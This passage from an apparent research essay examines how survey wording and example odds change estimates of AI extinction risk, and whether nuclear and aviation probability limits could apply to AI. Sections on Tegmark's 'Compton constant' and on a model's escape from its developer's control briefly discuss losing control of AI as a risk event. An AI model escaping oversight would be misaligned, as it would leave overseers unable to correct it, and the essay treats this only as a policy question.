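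FRI then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to estimate the chance of outcomes such as human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". FRI included the ten examples because it suspected that people who name a small probability often cannot tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000.

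With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, not counting future generations, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. On Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale, where each band spans two orders of magnitude, the same sample's answers would differ by almost three bands. A later FRI project found a much smaller gap, even though it recruited people because they disagreed about AI. Its worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and its sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a factor of 250.

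The medians make the change look more uniform than it was. A median is the middle respondent's answer, so it becomes tiny once slightly more than half the sample gives tiny answers, even if everyone else stays at 5 or 10 percent. The "1 in X" format also has no natural lower limit. A respondent who thinks extinction is practically impossible can add as many zeros as she likes, and the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion may mean little to her.

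The median for extinction caused by AI hardly changed relative to the median for extinction from all causes, going from 40 percent of it in the first survey to 50 percent in the second. These shares are rough because medians of different questions don't have to add up. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how much AI contributes to the danger, despite having almost no stable idea of how large the danger is.

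### Format and examples changed together

FRI's second form added both a list of examples and a new way of answering, so the fall may not all be due to anchoring on the examples. Neither survey made one change without the other, so comparing the two can't separate their effects.

| | No examples | Ten examples with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 5% | missing |
| Answer as "1 in X" | missing | 1 in 15 million |

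To separate the two causes, researchers would randomly assign new respondents to all four cells. Those in the top right would see the same examples as percentages, with 0.0003 percent for lightning and 0.00001 percent for the newborn president. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the format, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the examples.

Since the answers span so many orders of magnitude, it makes sense to compare them as ratios. If the format alone divides the median by *f*, the examples alone divide it by *e*, and combining them has no additional effect, then *f* × *e* = 750,000. Each might account for a factor of about 870, or one might account for nearly all of the reduction. But perhaps neither has much effect without the other, since the "1 in X" format makes a tiny probability easy to write and the examples make it seem like a normal answer.

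People who saw the second form had already answered the question once, and some may have taken its examples of coin tosses and lightning strikes as a hint that their first answer had been too high. Random assignment would also avoid this problem if each person answered only once.

FRI has done part of this in further work that kept the "1 in X" format but removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Karger reports that several respondents then chose the lowest number left, so the examples clearly affected their answers, whatever effect the format had. The original medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, fit the same pattern because both are close to the listed odds of a newborn becoming president. Karger suggests that the respondents who chose the lowest number may be very badly calibrated, or may be using it to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their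 number is not really an estimate and would change with the list.

Research suggests that the format of a probability matters too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide for people who present data to the public, reports that a risk of "1 in 20" generally seems larger to readers than one of "5 percent". Someone who wants to express the same mild worry in both formats would therefore pick a lower probability when writing odds. This effect matches the direction of the difference in FRI's results, but it could hardly explain a factor of 750,000. The guide also advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" when X differs, which FRI's respondents had to do.

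### Older experiments that changed one thing at a time

Psychologists had studied both causes separately decades earlier, using risks whose true size was known.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues reported the classic experiment on the effect of an example in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes, ranging from botulism to heart disease. To give a sense of the scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another group that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were accurate, and both groups answered with a number of deaths.

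The group that learned the motor accident figure gave estimates roughly two to five times as high as the other group's. The gap would have been a factor of 50 if people had scaled their answers to the figure they were given, and there would have been no gap if they had ignored it. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, the estimates moved between about a fifth and two-fifths of the distance between the two reference figures, an effect about as strong as in the wheel of fortune experiment. The two groups also ranked the causes of death in much the same order, just as FRI's respondents gave AI a similar share of the danger on both forms.

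*Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) found that the format of a question can change people's estimates even without example odds, such as those of a lightning strike. The study asked how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, in several mathematically equivalent ways. Some people estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza sufferers died. Others estimated how many people survived influenza for each person who died, which is close to filling in "1 in X". The first group's typical answer was about 390 deaths per 100,000 cases, while the second group's was equivalent to 26, a fifteenth as many. For car accidents, the answers in the two formats differed by a factor of about 200.

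Given these results, both the format and the examples probably contributed to FRI's result, and the format may have contributed more than the word "anchoring" suggests. But multiplying the largest effects in the two experiments, 200 and 5, gives a factor of only 1,000, which leaves a further factor of 750 unexplained. This may be partly because FRI showed ten examples, some of them extremely rare, while Lichtenstein and colleagues gave each group a single figure. Knowledge probably matters too. Most people have known someone who had a stroke and have never heard of a neighbour dying of botulism, which limits how far a reference figure can move their estimates, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

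### Whether experts are less affected

Few policymakers will base a decision on paid survey respondents' estimates of extinction risk, but many have read that experts put the risk at several percent. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, FRI had not tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters, so it was not known whether their medians would fall too.

An FRI staff member, replying to this worry online in a personal capacity, thought that the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would fall less than the public's. The staff member argued that most of the experts had considered views on these risks before they joined, so the format would affect their answers less, and that superforecasters, who work with probabilities regularly, should be less confused by a switch between percentages and odds. This is plausible, but their estimates could still fall a great deal. If the superforecasters'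 estimate of 1 percent fell by three orders of magnitude, half as many as the public's, it would become 1 in 100,000.

Experiments on other professions are only partly reassuring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale took estate agents and business students in Tucson, Arizona, to see a house and gave them a thick packet of information about it. One version of the packet listed an asking price of $65,900, and the other $83,900. Agents who saw the low price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the high price at $75,190. The $18,000 gap in asking price moved the agents' valuations by about $7,400, or 41 percent of the gap, compared with 48 percent for the students. The agents were more likely than the students to deny that the asking price had influenced them.

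An asking price carries some information about a house, so the agents were partly justified in responding to it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals responded to a number that had no bearing on the case. Each of them rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 proposed about five.

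Estate agents and lawyers are used to the units they work in, and everyone in these experiments was choosing from a narrow range of sensible answers. Experts on extinction have no such range, but many of them have argued about the probability for years, and someone who has publicly defended 10 percent is unlikely to abandon it after seeing a list of example odds that includes lightning.

The tournament offers some indirect evidence. FRI's background documents for the question on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent. The AI experts' first median was 6 percent. They may have been close to 5 percent because the list influenced them, or because they already belonged to the community that had produced the estimates. The superforecasters had the same documents and gave 0.5 percent, so the list did not pull everyone towards 5 percent. During the tournament,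 Karger saw experts cite the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and superforecasters reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

### AI researchers and the order of the question

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in California, give more direct evidence that wording affects AI experts' answers. The group has run them since 2016 among people who publish at the leading machine learning conferences. The main question is when AI will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

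Researchers can ask this in two ways. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes asking for the probability of an outcome from asking for a quantile, the value that a quantity will stay below with a given probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two. Some gave the probability that the machines would exist within a certain number of years (the fixed-year version), and others gave the number of years until that probability reached a certain level, such as 50 percent (the fixed-probability version).

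The answers should agree. Suppose *F*(*t*) is a researcher's probability that the machines will exist within *t* years, which cannot fall as *t* rises. If her probability reaches 50 percent within 40 years, her *F*(40) must be at least 50 percent. So if half of all researchers give 40 years or less as the time to reach 50 percent, half should also give a probability of at least 50 percent when asked about 40 years. Both medians should then lie at the same point on the curve.

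Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machine intelligence later when asked about a fixed year than when asked about a fixed probability. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reported in *Some Survey Results!* (2017) that the median answer to the fixed-probability question was 40 years for a 50 percent chance. When respondents were asked for the probability within 40 years, the median was only 30 percent. The same pattern appeared for most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey. AI Impacts' published forecasts combine answers to both versions, which is a reasonable compromise, but anyone who reads only the final date won't see the disagreement.

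Answers to the extinction questions were similarly inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that one group in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Since many people answer in round numbers, a small change in opinion can also move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

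These effects are modest compared with a factor of 750,000. But every version of the AI Impacts questions asked for percentages or years, and none presented odds of 1 in 10 million as a normal answer. The surveys show that wording affects AI researchers' answers, but not how the same researchers would respond to FRI's second form.

### Which answer to believe

FRI's result, a fall from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, doesn't establish that high estimates of extinction from AI are an artefact of asking in percentages. Some readers have taken it as a sign that they are, and they may be right. But if FRI had used the two forms in the opposite order and got the same answer to each, the estimate would have risen by just as much, and nobody would have concluded that the low estimate was the artefact. A shift this large shows that at least one of the two answers is far from the truth, and possibly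 both.

There are reasons to distrust each of the estimates. People who answer in percentages rarely go below 1 percent, and they use small whole numbers loosely. For many people, a figure like 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, was asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She called herself an optimist and said it was not zero, but maybe 15 percent.

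The low median, 1 in 15 million, has a different problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million. The comparison is loose because his figure includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. But asteroids are among the best-understood hazards and, on his account, among the smallest. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes implies that asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI together are much less dangerous than Ord thinks asteroids are alone. Few respondents can have meant that, so the example odds on the form probably produced the low median.

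FRI's researchers and their readers also disagree about whether forecasters usually overstate or understate very small probabilities. In its plans for further research, FRI argued that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, it is safer to treat the lower figure as the higher one. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on those plans, a reader objects that people are much more likely to overstate a minute probability than to understate it, because they so rarely think about events that unlikely. The reader adds that a few errors in the other direction would hardly affect a median. This seems right for people answering in percentages with no examples, but it is less convincing for people who have just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president, since they have already been thinking about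 very unlikely events.

The same comment proposes a method without examples, in which respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. People who know nothing about lightning could use it. However, respondents would still see numbers before giving an estimate, and a menu that stopped at 1 in 10,000 might produce different answers from one that went down to 1 in a billion.

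Examples can also correct an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies to stings are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure raised her estimate because she knew something that connected the two risks. Karger cautions that one success does not show that examples help on average.

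No one can run the same check on human extinction. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of such risks get feedback on accuracy only slowly and have few good short-term proxies for the outcome. Karger proposes comparing ways of asking about rare events with known rates, then moving gradually to harder questions, such as the chance that a random person will die by lightning in 50 years' time. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Karger reported that, among the first few hundred participants, some methods produced more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, though he did not yet know whether the result would last.

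Karger accepts that even a clear winner would leave a gap between lightning and AI, because only lightning has a record of past deaths. For now, he suggests that people who use these estimates in their models add some uncertainty to account for how FRI asked the question.

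## Nuclear probability limits proposed for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave example odds only to show respondents what a small probability looks like. Some people who want stricter control of AI would use small probabilities as limits that a developer must meet before releasing a system, and they often cite nuclear precedents. One is the chance of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the American atomic bomb project, supposedly accepted before the first test in 1945. Another is the benchmark that American regulators use for how often a reactor's core may overheat and start to melt. Unlike Compton's figure, which he may never have set, the reactor benchmark has a derivation that anyone can follow and an accident record to compare it with.

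### Compton's three in a million

The fear began in 1942, when Edward Teller asked a handful of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy caused further collisions, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theoretical division, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview that the science writer John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

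The number came much later, in a 1959 article about Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Philip Ball in Nautilus, she reported that Compton would go ahead only if the calculated chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and that it was. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold her story in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 1975, and people have repeated it ever since.

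Accounts of the limit do not always give the same number. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as "slightly less" than one in three million. Buck's figure, three in a million, is nine times as large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ (three in 100,000), which is ten times Buck's figure and 90 times Horgan's. Nobody seems to have noticed these differences, perhaps because nobody has had to apply the number.

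The figure's meaning has also changed. Buck presented three in a million as the most danger Compton would tolerate, and the calculated chance as a separate, slightly lower number. In the later versions, the figure is the chance the physicists calculated. People who use "Compton's number" may therefore be using either a limit on acceptable risk or an estimate of the actual risk.

Bethe denied that there was any such number. In his reply to Dudley in the Bulletin, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, so the idea went on "spooking in his mind". Ball also has doubts about Buck's interview, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

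Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the test, although work on the question had begun during the war. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release in a very hot region of air with the energy the region would lose. Even at temperatures well above those they expected from a bomb, the losses were larger, so any burning would die out. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but gave no probability. They added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable, a more cautious ending than Bethe's "impossible".

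Bethe was right about the air, but a calculation that rules something out may itself contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg write the total chance of a disaster *X*, given an argument *A* that it won't happen, as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A* is sound) × P(*A* is sound) + P(*X* | *A* is flawed) × P(*A* is flawed).

Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists of 1945 had made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if they had. The chance of ignition from such a mistake is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Buck's limit. Weapons physicists did make a serious mistake in 1954, when a hydrogen bomb they tested exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. Meeting a limit of three in a million would therefore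 have depended mainly on the chance of human error, which no one at Los Alamos is known to have estimated.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to follow Compton's supposed example. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in building the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence should calculate the probability of losing control of it, since "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls this probability the Compton constant, but acknowledges that the story behind the name is apocryphal.

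Tegmark's own figure is 90 percent. It comes from a mathematical model of how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. He and his students write that more realistic tests would give a better estimate.

Tegmark's proposal borrows Compton's calculation but doesn't set a limit on the acceptable probability. The omission hardly matters while everyone accepts a 90 percent estimate for losing control, which would exceed any sane limit, but it would matter if a company calculated 0.1 percent and asked whether it could go ahead. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the "political will" for global safety rules. That could happen, but forecasters in the tournament barely moved closer together after months of argument, and companies have more reason than forecasters to prefer a low number.

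The physicists could also write equations for the energy that burning air would gain and lose, while AI developers have nothing comparable for a large model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events it treats as unacceptable. The Los Alamos report offered something close to such a guarantee. Touzet and colleagues want research into AI designs that people can verify, so that similar guarantees become possible for AI. On their view, the lesson of Trinity would be to build systems that people understand well enough to rule an outcome out, more than to pick a small enough probability.

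### Where one in 10,000 comes from

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its safety goals in August 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and four months after Chernobyl. Under its policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death that a plant's neighbours already face, and no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of cancer.

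About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and a nuclear plant should add no more than a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million, to a neighbour's yearly risk of sudden death. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the same fraction gives a limit of 2 in a million for cancer deaths. Nobody can check rates that small by counting deaths, so the NRC chose an earlier event whose probability engineers could estimate. That event was core damage, which happens when cooling fails and the fuel overheats and begins to melt.

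Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the chain-of-failures method mentioned earlier. They use records and tests to estimate the probability of each failure, such as a burst pipe or a pump that does not start, and then combine these probabilities. In 1990 the NRC accepted a benchmark for core damage of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

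The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is consistent with the cancer goal of 2 in a million only if core damage has less than a 2 percent chance of giving any particular neighbour a fatal cancer (2 in a million divided by 1 in 10,000 is 0.02). NRC staff put that chance well below 2 percent, partly because a thick containment building surrounds the reactor and people nearby can leave. The benchmark therefore depends on the effects of reactor accidents as much as on a judgement about acceptable danger. If meltdowns usually killed everyone within ten miles, the same health goals would have led to a far lower figure.

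*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes the benchmark as one that the NRC requires operators to show they meet. It also lists an American limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity and a stricter French limit of 10⁻⁵ for core damage. The American figures are less firm than this description suggests. The NRC uses them as goals for judging whether its rules are strict enough, and a plant does not lose its licence simply because an estimate exceeds them.

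### How the benchmark compares with the record

At 10⁻⁴ core damage events per reactor-year, the world's roughly 440 power reactors would together have 440 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.044 events a year, or about one every 23 years. A limit that makes core damage unlikely at any single plant therefore allows three or four events worldwide in a long human lifetime.

The record is a little worse than the benchmark. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which the benchmark would allow two core damage events. The well-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. The rate is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year counting accidents, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ counting reactors, and including partial meltdowns at small early plants would raise both. Luck could explain the difference, because even at a true rate of exactly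 10⁻⁴, three or more accidents would occur in 20,000 reactor-years about a third of the time. The NRC also never licensed Chernobyl's design, and American plants have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years.

The comparison looks much worse for large releases. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year implies 0.02 of them in 20,000 reactor-years, but there have been two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is a hundred times as many. The NRC regulated neither plant, although Fukushima's reactors were of American design. Two accidents are a small sample, but a factor of 100 is hard to attribute to chance.

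Seventy years of nuclear power have produced barely enough reactor-years to check a limit of one in 10,000 by counting, and regulators could check it only because they agreed on what to count.

### What would replace the reactor-year

Reactors are easy to count because each one stands in one place, starts and stops on known dates, and can't be copied a thousand times overnight. AI could be counted in several different units, and the same limit of 10⁻⁴ a year means very different things for each. The numbers of AI units below are invented for illustration.

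| Unit | Number in use | Events allowed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 440 | 0.044 a year, or one in 23 years |
| AI developer | 10 | 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years |
| AI model | 50 | 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years |
| Running copy of a model | 1 million | 100 a year |

A regulator who set the limit per running copy would allow 100,000 times as many disasters as one who set it per developer. Developers could also influence some of the counts. For example, a company could multiply the number of accidents its limit allows by splitting one product into several models.

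Adding up the risks from individual reactors also works best when they fail independently, but at Fukushima one tsunami disabled three reactors. A flaw in a widely used AI model would similarly be present in every copy, so adding up small independent chances would give a misleading picture of how disasters would occur.

Exposure is also harder to define. Someone can steal a model during training, before the developer has released anything. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, that new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable after release. They want developers to assess each system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A company cannot shut down a model it has published for anyone to download, so the "model-years" accumulate indefinitely.

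*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* raises the same question. The Compton constant covers a single attempt to keep a powerful system under control, and the paper notes that people also need to know how often such attempts occur. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, the chance that a hundred attempts all succeed is about 37 percent.

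Aviation regulators have divided a total risk limit among many sources. The American limit for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour. Regulators derived it from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults caused about one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of that total. An AI regulator could likewise set a total for the whole world and divide it among companies. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns the procedures of one company at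 a time.

A different approach avoids a fixed unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. This measures how much a system adds to an existing danger, which seems the right comparison for misuse. The rule still needs a time period and a baseline that includes the systems already on the market. If ten companies in turn each add just under the permitted amount, the total increase is nearly ten times what any one was allowed.

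### What would replace core damage

Core damage is a convenient event to limit because engineers can define it physically and tell afterwards whether it happened. It also comes before any harm to the public, so a regulator can learn from it without waiting for deaths. In the Three Mile Island accident, for example, about half of the core melted but little radioactivity was released.

The limits that AI companies already use are based on what their models can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. These *capability thresholds* are measurable, but they are a poor match for core damage. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability test score should be one input to a risk estimate. A dangerous capability is more like the radioactive fuel in every working reactor than like the melting of that fuel.

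Theft of a model, or a model's escape from its developer's control, would be a closer match because each is an event that comes before the harm. But one in 10,000 was tolerable for reactors because there was a good estimate of how much harm usually follows, and these events have no such estimate. Caputo and colleagues say that the severity of losing control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. An escaped model might do nothing of note, or it might do irreparable harm. AI also has no equivalent of a reactor's containment building, whose strength engineers can test.

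A regulator could limit the final harm instead of an intermediate event, as some AI laws do when they define a catastrophe by deaths or dollars. The NRC's method gives a limit for human extinction directly, because each person's yearly risk of dying in an event that kills everyone equals the event's yearly probability. If AI may add no more than 0.1 percent to the yearly risk of accidental death, which is 5 in 10,000, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year for all AI systems together. That is 200 times stricter than the core damage benchmark. It may still be too lax, since the NRC's goals cover only the risk to individual neighbours, not the loss of every future generation. Someone who expects very large benefits from AI might argue for a looser limit.

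The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is equivalent to about 5 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times this limit. The experts' 3 percent is nearly 800 times the limit. But the public's answer of 1 in 30 million, given after reading the example odds, is about a thousandth of it. Whether AI meets a limit borrowed from reactors therefore depends far more on whom a regulator asks, and how, than on exactly where the regulator sets it.

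### The case for a number, and the doubts

Behrens and Özcan argue that governments should not wait for a disaster before setting limits. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. They also looked at how countries regulate nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. AI companies mostly set their own limits and check their own compliance. This is a good argument for having government agencies set the limits for AI and requiring companies to show that they meet them, though not necessarily for using the reactor industry's numbers.

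Koessler and colleagues argue that the main advantage of a limit on risk is that it is more principled than a limit on capabilities, because it directly states how much danger is too much. Its main weakness is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. They therefore recommend that companies write down the risk they would accept, use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mostly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a system.

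Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative for Caputo and colleagues' memo went further, at least for some dangers. Where modelling is possible, they want each system assigned to a band according to its "X% chance of Y harm". A common metric would let people add up the risk from different companies, and let each company compare safety measures by how much risk they remove for their cost. The experts think cybersecurity is the best place to start, since people already report attacks and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. Where estimates have unacceptably large error bars, they would use written scenarios instead.

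Caputo and colleagues also propose safety buffers to avoid placing a system near a threshold in too low a band. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer aiming for 1 in 10,000 would have to show 1 in 100,000. This is sensible engineering for errors of that size. For extinction from AI, the buffer would have to be a factor of 250 to cover the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, and many developers would then pass or fail depending on which group made the estimate.

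Similar doubts came up at a workshop that the British government's AI Security Institute held with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The account in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants, who included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, gave two reasons why AI limits would be hard to set. AI systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and they are general-purpose, so no one can list all their uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise calls risk limits "currently challenging to implement" and contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data. The Forum represents large AI developers, which would have to meet any such limits, but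 independent researchers make the same complaint.

Some at the workshop objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. A 1975 government study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, before any large commercial reactor had suffered one. Three Mile Island followed within four years, and by 1986 the world still had only about 4,000 reactor-years of experience. But the engineers of 1975 knew how often pumps, valves and generators fail, because other industries had used them for decades. An AI model has no parts with a comparable service record. The objection shows that a regulator can set a limit before the first disaster, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could tell whether an AI system meets that limit.

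Setting a limit is a separate task from checking whether AI meets it. At a November 2024 workshop summarised by the OECD (2025), some experts distinguished the risk that a society will tolerate, which is a question of values, from the risk that a system poses, which researchers can investigate. A parliament could decide today that AI may add no more than 5 in 10 million a year to anyone's risk of death, but researchers might need decades to find out whether AI stays within that limit. The workshop's participants also warned that a precise-looking probability hides the value judgement inside it. The figure of one in 10,000, for example, depends on the NRC's choice of 0.1 percent, which no calculation could have produced.

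### What 166 experts thought of borrowed limits

Attendees at the November meeting also heard early results from a survey on these questions. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Schuett and colleagues discuss most of the results as averages, which don't show how many respondents agreed. An average of 0.6 could mean that nearly everyone agreed mildly, or that a majority who agreed strongly outweighed a minority who disagreed strongly.

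| Statement about limits on risk | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes them hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about releasing a system | 1.22 |
| Limits from other industries might not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| They should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should rest on limits from other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
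| They should rest on weighing costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| They should rest on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

On average, respondents agreed that AI limits should build on those of other industries, and also that those limits might not apply. These answers are compatible, because the first statement was about adapting the limits and the second was only that they "might not be applicable". Someone could accept the nuclear industry's reasoning but reject its number. Yet respondents were neutral about using the risks of daily life, which is close to how the NRC arrived at its goals. They may have wanted a nuclear limit without thinking about how it was derived. However, the survey's wording was about risks that people seem to accept, for instance when they drive, which is not quite the same as a comparison with cancer and accident rates.

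In the survey, 32.2 percent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds of any kind should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the highest neutral share for any statement. The average response was 0.62. Respondents leaned against a single limit for unacceptable risk (−0.67), though 9.9 percent said they did not know. They favoured separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

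Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. Only 116 people finished the survey, and the questions on borrowing from other industries drew about 117 to 131 answers each. Nobody asked respondents directly whether limits are a good idea for AI, so the survey may have led them to assume so. The evidence for numerical limits is also not fully independent, since Jonas Schuett worked on the survey, Koessler and colleagues' paper and the Oxford memo.

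The respondents agreed strongly that a company whose system exceeds a limit should examine it further before release (1.49). On average, they were neutral (0.00) about the statement that, because risk estimates are so unreliable, exceeding a limit should not be part of a strict rule against release. The experts as a group therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the kind of rule that Buck attributed to Compton.

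## Climate thresholds set by expert judgement

The experts in the OECD survey mildly favoured basing AI risk limits on expert opinion. Climate scientists have set thresholds that way since 2001, in diagrams for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. These diagrams, known as "burning embers", usually show a row of vertical bars beside a temperature scale. Each bar changes from white at the bottom to yellow and then red as the temperature rises, and diagrams since 2014 have added purple above the red.

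The diagrams exist because governments promised in a 1992 treaty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not say how much warming was dangerous. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a history by scientists who worked on many of the diagrams, says the 2001 authors decided no single measure could cover all the harms. They sorted the harms into five "reasons for concern" and gave each its own bar. They left out green in case readers took it to mean safe, and blurred the borders between colours because they did not consider them exact thresholds.

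Many readers have seen thresholds in the IPCC's diagrams. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (2021) points out that the IPCC has never explicitly named 1.5 °C or 2 °C as the point where warming becomes intolerable, but that the diagrams did much to establish the idea that such a point exists.

### What the colours mean

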